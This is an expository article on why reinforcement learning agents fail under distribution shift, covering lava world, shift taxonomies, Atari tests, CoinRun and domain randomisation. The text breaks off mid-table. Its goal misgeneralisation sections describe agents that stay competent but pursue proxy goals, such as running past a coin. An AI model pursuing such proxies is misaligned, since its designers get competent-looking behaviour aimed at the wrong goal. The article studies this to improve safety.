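# Robustness to Distribution Shift in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Why It Is Hard to Specify

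## What reinforcement learning optimises and what changes at deployment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts comes to favour the behaviour that earns more. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists competitive games, robotics, healthcare and the later stages of training large language models among its uses now.

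An agent learns in one set of conditions, often a simulator, and is then deployed, or put to use, in another. The two rarely match exactly. For example, the floor may be more slippery, a camera may sit at a different angle, or a door may have moved. Such a difference between training and deployment conditions is called a distribution shift. An agent is robust if its performance stays acceptable under a stated range of distribution shifts.

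The definition needs the words "a stated range" because, as Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, researchers often call a method robust to distribution shift in general after testing it under one or two particular changes. A shift can enter at five places in the exchange between agent and environment, and a good result for one does not establish a good result for the others.

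### Lava world as a decision process

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, published a set of small test environments, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In one of them, lava world, the agent has to walk from a start cell to a goal cell past a lake of lava, crossing by a "bridge" of safe cells. Like most work in the field, they treat the task as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

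| Part | Symbol | In lava world |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | The agent's position and the layout of the grid |
| Action | $a$ | One step left, right, up or down |
| Transition probabilities | $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | A step moves the agent one cell, or leaves it in place if a wall is in the way |
| Reward | $r(s, a)$ | −1 for every step, +50 for entering the goal |
| Starting distribution | $\rho$ | The same start cell in the same layout, every time |
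| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | 0.99 for the agents in the experiment |

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and in lava world it lasts at most 100 steps. A level is one version of an environment, so each position of the bridge makes a different level.

What the agent learns is a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. The return is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. An agent that reaches the goal in ten steps collects 50 − 10 = 40 before discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 50 that lies ten steps ahead counts as $50 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 45. Since the start, the transitions and the policy itself may all involve chance, training aims at the average, the expected return:

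$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad s_0\sim\rho,\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Training is meant to maximise the objective, which is the discounted sum of rewards in an episode, averaged over all the ways the episode could go. In each episode, a starting state is drawn, then the policy chooses each action and the environment determines each next state.

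It is worth writing the same quantity in a second form, because the trouble at deployment is already visible in it. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. Then

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

A state that the policy never reaches has weight zero in this sum, so what the agent would do there does not affect its score. Chen and colleagues restate the classical result that some single policy is optimal from every state, and that standard algorithms can compute it if the transitions and rewards are known exactly. But maximising $J$ from one starting point does not distinguish that policy from others with the same score. The states of a level with the bridge in another place also have weight zero in the objective.

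### What happened when the bridge moved

Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, two neural-network algorithms that were recent at the time, for a million steps in one level. They then tested the agents in levels where the bridge was one cell higher or lower. A2C averaged a return of −78.5 and Rainbow −72.5. These are very poor results, since an agent that only walked into a wall for a full episode would score −100. The agents behaved erratically. Some ran straight at the lava, and others kept bumping into the same wall until the episode ended.

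The agents received the whole grid as input at every step, including the change, but training gave them no incentive to use that information. On the training level, the policies "walk along this row" and "walk where there is no lava" can produce the same steps and so the same return. The two policies behave differently only once the bridge moves.

Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that would pass the test. One detects the lava as the agent moves and steers around it. The other takes the path that stays as far from the lava as possible in the training level, which leaves some margin when the edge of the lake shifts. They deliberately excluded the simpler remedy of training on many bridge positions, because the test would then be too similar to training to require much generalisation.

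The 2017 results are dated and came from tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the test with language models, giving them the grid as text and the available actions but no description of the goal or rewards. Four models from 2025 averaged between −54.7 and −6.5, against an estimated maximum of about 40. GPT-5-mini got around the lava in one episode, but in another it walked up into the lava after misjudging whether it was in line with the gap. This failure differs somewhat from the one in 2017, because nobody had trained these models on the original level, so they had no learned behaviour to carry over from it. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the task by reinforcement learning, training and validation scores rose steadily, and lava world became the clearest success among the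 four environments they trained on. The task itself is therefore easy enough to learn, and the difficulty in the original experiment was learning a policy from one level that also works in another.

Lava world also helps to distinguish specification problems from robustness problems. A specification is a statement of what is wanted, precise enough to be optimised or checked. Each of the gridworlds has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance score that captures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a problem one of specification if the two differ and one of robustness if they are identical. Lava world is a robustness problem because the agents failed even though the reward was correct.

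Leike and colleagues use this division to suggest giving priority to specification problems. An agent that became more robust would collect more reward, so robustness problems tend to correct themselves, whereas a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to repair it. The argument seems right for an agent that keeps learning after the change, or whose training already includes changes of that kind. It is much weaker for an agent trained on only one bridge, because no reward it receives in training depends on how it would cope with another. Designers who want the agent to cope with other bridges have to build that into the training objective somehow, so they must specify robustness too, by saying which changes they mean and how well the agent has to do under them.

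### How an agent's own actions change what it sees

Distribution shift is also a problem in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with the names of the objects in them. But in that setting, a mistake on one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. The usual theory assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A reinforcement learning agent violates this assumption because its actions affect its next input.

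*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how many mistakes this can cause. Suppose a policy learns by copying an expert and makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. Over $T$ independent inputs, it would make $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average. In a sequential task, a mistake at step $t$ can take the policy to a state the expert never visited, where its training gives no guarantee, and it may then go wrong at every one of the remaining $T-t$ steps. Because the first mistake could happen at any step, the expected total can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1. Quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so it is not just the result of a loose proof.

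Their remedy is to let the learner act, collect the states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in them. The extra cost then grows only as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small when recovery is easy, but it can be as large as $T$ when one step ends in lava, because even the expert cannot recover from that.

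Reinforcement learning has something like this remedy built in, because the agent trains on the states its own behaviour leads to. This works while the agent stays among familiar states, but those can cover a very narrow range. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that successive states are often nearly identical, so a long training run contains much less information than its length suggests.

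Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) measured this narrowness in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* by changing only the state in which an agent started. They let one trained agent run, then handed over in the middle of a successful run to another agent trained separately on the same task. In Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body that must run without falling, agents trained with the widely used PPO algorithm failed 3.9% of the time in regular testing, but 81.6% of the time when they started from states that other PPO agents had reached. Those states were recoverable, since the agents that had reached them almost always carried on without falling. Lan and colleagues found that Humanoid agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, each balanced by holding the upper body in their own fixed posture, and had to get back to that posture after a handover without losing balance. On Ant, a four-legged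 body that is much harder to topple, PPO agents failed only about 3.5% of the time after a handover. The danger of unfamiliar states therefore depends a good deal on how forgiving the task is.

Recent robot policies show the same pattern. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) compares a policy trained by reinforcement learning, starting from one demonstration, with a policy trained on 50 human demonstrations. On a task with two grocery items, after a position shift of 5 centimetres, the reinforcement-learning policy succeeded 52.7% of the time and the other policy 94.7%. At 10 centimetres, the figures were 14.0% and 68.7%. The paper attributes much of the gap to the narrow band of states that the reinforcement-learning policy had seen around its single demonstration. Extra training on a graded series of positions raised its success rate at 10 centimetres to 28.7%,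 still far below the other policy's.

A small disturbance can grow. It moves the agent slightly off its usual path and into an unfamiliar state, where the agent chooses an odd action that leads to an even less familiar one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that agents built on language models can also change the environment they work in through their actions, which creates feedback loops.

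### A named safety problem

Researchers had studied shifts between training and test data for years before anyone treated them as an AI safety problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) did so in a research agenda about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had a certain task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts accidents into three groups by where the process goes wrong. In the first, the designer specified the wrong objective. In the second, the objective is good but takes too many resources to evaluate often. In the third, the objective is correct but the system behaves badly because it learned from too little data or the wrong data. The paper places "robustness to distributional shift" in this third group. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the scheme a commonly cited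 taxonomy.

Amodei and colleagues use an office cleaning robot as their running example. A robot that learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning agents work well may damage an office with them, and one that has never encountered a pet may try to wash it with soap. They worried most that such errors can be silent, giving nobody a reason to step in. Speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings, for example, did badly on noisy ones and often assigned high confidence to their wrong answers.

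They therefore wanted a system under a new distribution to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They called this "performs reasonably" and did not turn it into a formula. The relay experiments give some evidence of how well an agent's own estimates can serve as a warning. SAC agents compute a running prediction of their future return. In Humanoid states taken over from other SAC agents, this prediction averaged 103 where the agent went on to fall and 305 where it did not, compared with about 590 on the agent's own familiar states. Although the averages differ in the expected direction, the two groups overlap widely, with standard deviations of 136 and 182, so a low prediction in any single state would be an unreliable warning.

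People can also find out by examining the agent. An explanation here is information about how an agent decides, in a form people can use to predict or check its decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts their methods by what they explain: the whole policy, a particular stretch of behaviour, or a single action. In lava world, a useful explanation would show whether the agent is following a fixed row or avoiding lava. Anyone who knew that could predict the test result before the bridge moved, even though the two policies have identical training returns.

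This leaves two questions. Can robustness be written as an objective, so that training produces policies that still perform well under the shifts people care about? And if the objective misses something, can explanations of the agent reveal the resulting failure before deployment?

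## How trained agents fail when conditions change

The agents in lava world failed when the layout of the level changed. This result does not show how they would have handled a slippery floor or a tilted camera with the layout unchanged. Saying what an agent is robust to first requires a list of the things that can change.

### Five places where a shift can enter

Wibowo and colleagues build such a list by writing down everything that happens in one step. The environment is in state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ of it and takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward $r$ follows. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

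$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

A separate mechanism produces each factor, and a shift is a change in at least one of these mechanisms. The first factor stands for an episode's initial state, $s_0$, because the dynamics produce every later state. The last column of the table gives the change that Wibowo and colleagues made in an experiment described below.

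| Where the shift enters | Factor | Example | Change in the gridworld experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $p(s_0)$ | The bridge in lava world is in another place | The agent starts on the right side of the grid, not at the bottom |
| Observation | $p(o\mid s)$ | A camera sits at a different angle | The agent's view slides by one cell along both axes |
| Execution of the policy | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | Engineers round a network's numbers to run it on cheaper hardware | The program rounds the scores from which it picks an action |
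| Transition dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | The floor is more slippery | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still |
| Reward | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | The price of a collision changes | Rewards for a step, a collision and the target go from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 |

The least obvious change is in how the policy is executed. The learned parameters stay the same, but the machine running them computes different action probabilities from the same observation.

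The definition excludes some things that look like shifts. An agent has not encountered a shift when its own small mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states, because the environment's rules have not changed. Obstacles that advance one cell at every step under a fixed rule are not a shift either, even though the scene keeps changing. If they begin to advance two cells per step, the dynamics have shifted.

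An agent cannot always detect a shift from what it observes. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. If the probability of starting on the left drops to 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored, the agent's first observation is still "left" 70% of the time. It can detect the shift only by moving and seeing its movements appear reversed.

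### Results with a fixed policy

Wibowo and colleagues sorted published benchmark results by where the shift enters, to see whether the location matters. In these tests the policy stopped learning after training, as it does in many deployed agents.

In one set of results, a PPO agent controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, earned a return of 5,751 with no disturbance. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in its observations cut this to 901, while the same amount of noise in its actions cut it to 3,790. Noise in the actions counts as a change in dynamics because the chosen action no longer has its usual effect. The comparison is loose because the same amount of noise may not be equally severe in observations and actions.

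On Adroit, a set of robot-hand tasks learned from images, which of two methods did better depended on what changed in the scene. PIE-G and SGQN succeeded in roughly 86% and 89% of training episodes, respectively. After a large change in colours, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. After a large change in camera position, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%. A test that changed only the colours would have favoured PIE-G, even though it did worse when the camera moved.

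An agent that handles one change may still fail under another in the same one of the five places. In the driving simulator CARLA, a method called SVEA scored about 90 in training and 98 in slightly different weather, but 3.3 on roads with a different layout. Weather and road layout both belong to the starting state, so a claim of robustness has to name both the place and the change. Wibowo and colleagues checked which shifts 11 studies of robust or adaptive methods had tested and found none in observation or execution. They chose the studies as illustrations and make no claim about the whole literature.

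### Results when learning continues

Wibowo and colleagues compared all five places in one environment, a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. The agent sees only the cells around it and can step in four directions or stay put. The researchers trained A2C, PPO, and DQN. DQN learns from a store of past experience, while the other two use only recent episodes. After 250 episodes, they made one of the five changes and let learning continue for 150 more. They ran each combination of algorithm and change five times.

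The table gives success rates averaged over the five runs. The first number in each cell is the lowest rate after the change, and the second is the rate at the end.

| Change after episode 250 | DQN (96% before) | A2C (81% before) | PPO (73% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 29% → 48% | 58% → 81% | 33% → 62% |
| Observation | 17% → 61% | 33% → 65% | 54% → 90% |
| Execution of the policy | 72% → 77% | 76% → 78% | 75% → 83% |
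| Transition dynamics | 66% → 91% | 41% → 44% | 29% → 40% |
| Reward | 46% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 50% → 62% |

DQN was far ahead before the change, but it finished first only after the changes in dynamics and reward. A2C finished first after the change of starting side, and PPO after the changes in observation and execution. Wibowo and colleagues also compute a score that combines average success, final success and speed of recovery, which gives the same five winners. Several of the differences are too small to rely on, because there were only five runs and they varied a good deal. But the gap under moving obstacles, 91% against 44% and 40%, is large enough to show that a method can be the best choice for one shift and a poor choice for another.

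PPO was still improving when the observation shift came, so some of its recovery to 90% is learning that would have happened anyway. For all three algorithms and all five changes, success over the whole run was lower than in a run with no change.

Continued learning helped the agents recover from the other shifts, but it made them worse at reaching the target after the reward shift. That shift raised the penalty for each step from almost nothing to a tenth of the reward for reaching the target. An agent with a fixed policy would have behaved exactly as before, because a policy acts on observations and the change in reward didn't alter them.

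Each success rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so one failure lowers it by at most two percentage points, and the rates can't show how far performance fell at the moment of the change. In the first episode after DQN had to start from a new side, its rate fell by exactly two points on average, which means it failed that episode in all five runs. The low points in the table are also 50-episode averages, so performance probably fell further over shorter stretches.

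### Losing competence

An agent's success rate can fall because it no longer does anything useful, or because it skilfully pursues something other than what its designers wanted. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which has happened. In lava world, the agents that ran at the lava or kept bumping into one wall had clearly lost their competence. GPT-5-mini's misjudged step into the lava was also a failure of competence.

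The loss can be partial. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, studied agents that decide how many copies of a program should run at once to serve incoming requests. Every 15 seconds the agent can add or remove up to two copies. Each copy costs a little, and the agent pays a penalty for every violation, meaning a step in which responses are too slow or too many requests fail. All the agents trained in a simulator on one traffic pattern, a random walk between 30 and 250 requests a minute, and then ran without retraining on five other patterns. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the fixed rule common in industry, which adjusts the number of copies to keep processors about 70% busy. These are the average numbers of violations:

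| Traffic | PPO | SAC | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk (used in training) | 12.6 | 1.9 | 10.8 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steadily rising | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bursty | 13.7 | 8.1 | 30.0 |
| Sudden threefold spike | 19.1 | 18.9 | 15.0 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret PPO's results as successful generalisation to three new traffic patterns and failure on two, bursty traffic and a spike. But PPO had 13.7 violations on bursty traffic, barely more than the 12.6 it had on its training traffic. The fixed rule was never trained, so its violations give a rough idea of how hard each pattern is. By that measure, bursty traffic is nearly three times as hard as the training traffic, and PPO coped with it rather well. The spike is a better candidate for a real loss of performance, because PPO did somewhat worse than the rule. The spike's request rates, between 80 and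 240 a minute, were within PPO's training range, so only the suddenness of the jump was new. However, the five trained copies of PPO differed so much (a standard deviation of 17.8) that the gap may be chance.

SAC had fewer violations than PPO on bursty traffic, but it kept more copies running. It averaged between 3.19 and 3.78 copies depending on the traffic, about 19% more at each end of the range than PPO's 2.68 to 3.18. Spare copies can absorb a burst before the agent has had time to react. Zhang and colleagues call this extra resource use a "transfer tax". The extra copies run all the time, even on constant traffic, where neither agent had violations. SAC did no better than PPO on the spike. It also had fewer violations on the training traffic, 1.9 to PPO's 12.6, which suggests a generally cautious policy more than a particular ability to handle new conditions.

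### Failing at easier games

An agent may do worse under new conditions only because those conditions are harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making the task easier. They took Atari games, a long-standing test of reinforcement learning, and altered values in the console's memory to remove enemies, stop traffic or change colours. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and received no training on the altered ones.

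They also tested people, to check that the changes were simplifications. The analysis covers 128 participants on 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. The table compares their scores with those of PPO and IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the game in parallel. Each cell gives the score on the original game and then on the altered one.

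| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, without monkeys and coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, without enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Frostbite, with ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Freeway, with all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing, with the player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
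| Pong, with an opponent that stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, with a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Kangaroo, the player climbs to rescue a young kangaroo while monkeys attack and throw coconuts. When the danger was removed, PPO scored zero. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the cars were stopped, PPO's score fell by three quarters, and two other algorithms, DQN and C51, scored zero. An agent that had learned how to cross a busy road should also be able to cross an empty one, so these agents had probably learned something else.

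There were exceptions. IMPALA did slightly better with the cars stopped and kept most of its margin in Pong, though its performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. PPO lost less than a fifth of its score in Space Invaders when the player's shields moved three pixels. People did not improve in every game either, scoring a little lower in the altered Bank Heist, where police cars constantly chase the player, and about a third lower in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, so that maze was probably not a simplification.

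The comparison with people is uneven. People always played the altered game last, when they had had the most practice, and they could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' policies stayed fixed. They also already knew what a road is. On the original games, they were often far worse than the agents. Even so, a policy that earns 13,525 points when monkeys are attacking and none when they are absent has not learned the game in the way its score suggests.

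Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the positions of objects instead of raw pixels, or an image with everything except the objects masked out. Two of the masked versions still scored 80 and 96 in Boxing when the player turned red, where ordinary PPO collapsed, but they scored zero in Freeway when the cars were stopped. Removing colour from the input protects an agent against changes of colour, but the designer has to know in advance that colour will change.

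Blüml and colleagues describe all these agents as misaligned, meaning that they choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. This description covers two different faults. Earlier work had found that Pong agents locate the ball by watching the opponent's paddle, which normally moves with it. When the opponent stands still, this method of finding the ball fails and the agent can no longer play competently, but there is no reason to think it is playing for anything other than points. Other agents navigate well but go to the wrong place, and the score alone does not show which fault an agent has.

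### Staying competent and pursuing the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. It is worth 10 points and ends the episode.

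In one experiment, agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 game levels, all of which had a coin at the far right, next to a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as skilfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour and earned the same reward. Going right was a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its capabilities under new conditions but pursues such a proxy. They contrast this with a capability generalisation failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. They measured the two separately, counting an agent that died or got stuck as a capability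 failure and one that missed the coin but reached the end of the level as goal misgeneralisation.

An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it somewhat less often than that, so seeing the coin influenced them slightly.

Every training level ended in a wall, so the agents might have learned to run to the wall rather than to "go right". Ordinary levels can't separate these two explanations of the behaviour, because the wall stops the agent either way. So Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it kept going right and passed through.

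PPO also trains a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward and so guides the policy's learning. The critic had learned another proxy. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, its prediction peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell once the agent had gone through, so someone who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

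Three further experiments, all in mazes, produced other proxies:

- Agents that had always found a piece of cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- Agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests by two to one, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered their discounted return.

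In the yellow gem case, it is not clear that the agent made a mistake. Nothing in training settled whether the target was a yellow thing or a line. If the designers meant a line, they had not expressed this in a way the agent could learn from.

### Defining a goal by behaviour

To say that an agent "pursues" a goal may seem to read too much into a neural network. Langosco and colleagues offer a definition that depends only on behaviour. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and compare two explanations of it. On one, the behaviour comes from an agent pursuing some reward $R$. On the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that links observations to actions without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability, averaged over the possible goals or the possible devices:

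$$A(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,\Pr(\tau\mid R),\qquad D(\tau)=\sum_d v(d)\,\Pr(\tau\mid d).$$

Here $A(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory if it comes from an agent, and $D(\tau)$ is its probability if it comes from a device. The weights $w(R)$ and $v(d)$ are the prior probabilities of each goal and each device. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, it earns little of the intended reward and $A(\tau)>D(\tau)$ on average. The second condition means that its behaviour is better explained as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of an aimless rule.

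Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld, using trajectories they had constructed as clear examples of each kind of failure. One policy walked straight to where the goal used to be, and the formula gave a probability above 99.9% that it was goal-directed. Another wandered at random until it happened on a path it had memorised, and its probability was about 7%. In a larger environment, the calculation quickly becomes too big to carry out. Someone also has to decide which goals to include and how likely each one is, which is difficult to do sensibly for a real agent. In practice, people judge by watching the agent, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun.

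The definition also separates goal misgeneralisation from a faulty reward. With a faulty reward, an agent can score highly while doing something its designers dislike. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, scored badly under a reward that was correct on every training and test level.

Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than loss of competence, because an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, whereas a competent one can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The argument is persuasive for very capable agents with a wide range of actions. For a robot near people, or a controller with no room for error, even an accident may be unacceptable. Loss of competence at least tends to be visible, as with the lava-world agents stuck at a wall, whereas a CoinRun agent still looks competent as it runs past the coin.

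This failure occurs only if training is varied enough to teach skills that survive the change and contains a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues point out that most realistic tasks meet both conditions. They expect an agent to adopt a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress, as keys did compared with chests.

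The 100,000 CoinRun training levels differed in their terrain, obstacles and enemies, which is why the agents could handle levels they had never seen. But the coin was in the same position in every level. When Langosco and colleagues varied its position in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed the coin much less often.

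## Maximising average reward over many training environments

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin because no training level had rewarded them for doing anything else. The natural remedy is to train on levels that reward different behaviour, and much of the work on robust reinforcement learning does this. The designer picks a distribution of training levels, and the agent maximises its average return over them. Whether this works depends on which situations the average includes and how heavily it weights each one.

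### Behaviour that the score does not depend on

Consider an environment with three states: a hall, a side room and a goal. Every episode starts in the hall. A step to the right leads to the goal, earns 1 and ends the episode. A step to the left leads to the side room and earns nothing. From the side room, a step to the right leads back to the hall, while a step to the left drops the agent down a shaft, which costs 10 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, two policies that differ only in the side room have these returns:

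| Policy | In the hall | In the side room | Return starting in the hall | Return starting in the side room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Right | Right | 1 | 0.9 |
| Careless | Right | Left | 1 | −10 |

Both policies are optimal for an agent that starts in the hall, because neither ever enters the side room. Further training does not favour either one. Algorithms such as PPO improve a policy by following the gradient of the expected return, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return most. The gradient weights each state by the time the policy spends there, so the side room has no effect on it. The agent's behaviour in that room depends instead on factors such as the network's initial parameters and how it generalises from the hall.

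A real agent explores, so early in training it will probably enter the side room and may learn to step right there. But it visits the room less often as its policy improves, and later changes to the network can undo what it learned there without lowering the score.

Now suppose a small share $\epsilon$ of training episodes start in the side room. The careful policy scores $(1-\epsilon)+0.9\epsilon$ and the careless one $(1-\epsilon)-10\epsilon$, a difference of $10.9\epsilon$. In principle, any positive $\epsilon$ makes the careful policy better, but if $\epsilon$ is tiny the agent has few examples to learn from. Langosco and colleagues made the same kind of change to CoinRun by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels.

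### Training in randomised simulators

Robotics researchers use this idea on a large scale. Simulated practice is cheap and safe, but a simulator never matches the real robot exactly, so they train on many different versions of the simulator at once. This is domain randomisation, and in its basic form it has five steps:

1. Choose which parameters of the simulator to vary, such as friction, the mass of an object or the position of a camera.
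2. Choose a range for each parameter and a distribution over it, usually uniform.
3. Draw a value for every parameter. Together the values define one level.
4. Let the agent act in that level, and update the policy from the rewards it collects.
5. Go back to step 3 and repeat until training ends.

If $\xi$ stands for the drawn values, $\mu$ for the distribution they come from and $J_\xi(\pi)$ for the expected return in the level that $\xi$ defines, training maximises

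$$J_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right].$$

According to *AgentRobustBench* (2026), the hope is that a broad enough training distribution makes the real environment less likely to fall outside it. The policy usually doesn't observe $\xi$, so it needs either one way of acting that works across the whole range or a way to identify the kind of environment it is in during the episode.

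The best-known result comes from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), in which OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to handle a Rubik's cube with one five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out the moves to solve the puzzle, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

Their earlier work had taken months of adjusting the ranges by hand, so they introduced automatic domain randomisation (ADR). Training starts in a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real robot. From time to time the program sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. It moves the edge outwards by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and back in if the average is below a lower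 one. The ranges therefore grow as the policy improves. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. Although gravity in the laboratory is constant, a policy that copes with such a wide range cannot rely on exact values, and this may also protect it against simulator errors that nobody anticipated.

Akkaya and colleagues tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. The table gives the average number of successes. Each width is the size of the typical range relative to the range in the hand-tuned version, calculated from a measure of range size that they report.

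| Ranges | Width relative to hand-tuned | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 1 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, same training time | At least 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest and largest run | At least 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did almost equally well in simulation, so their simulated scores did not predict how differently they would do on the robot. The robot averages are rough because each policy had only ten trials, but the gap between 2.7 and 13.3 is several times its likely error. The longest run also had far more training, so wider ranges may not fully explain its further gain.

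In ten trials with a Rubik's cube, the best policy completed half of a standard scramble 60% of the time and a full scramble, with 26 quarter-turns of a face, 20% of the time. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. The cube in these trials had built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the system had to read the angles from cameras, the rates fell to 20% and zero. The policy was trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

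Randomisation had its clearest effect on the neural network that located the cube in camera images. Without randomised images, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With them, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

Robots have since become much better. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that its table tennis robot Ace beat seven ranked professionals, including the world number 26, under official competition rules between February and April 2026. Ace learned by reinforcement learning. 虎嗅网's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026), a Chinese article on robots that play ball games, says that Ace uses simulation with randomisation to handle the brief, sensitive contact between racket and ball. Ace also relies on separate methods to estimate the state of play and keep its movements within limits, so randomisation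 explains only part of its success.

The effect of randomisation is easier to isolate in *DexSim2Real* (2026), which compares three ways of setting the ranges for a robot hand: fixed ranges, ADR, and a new method in which a large pretrained model guides the choice. The success rates on two of its six tasks were:

| Task | Method | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
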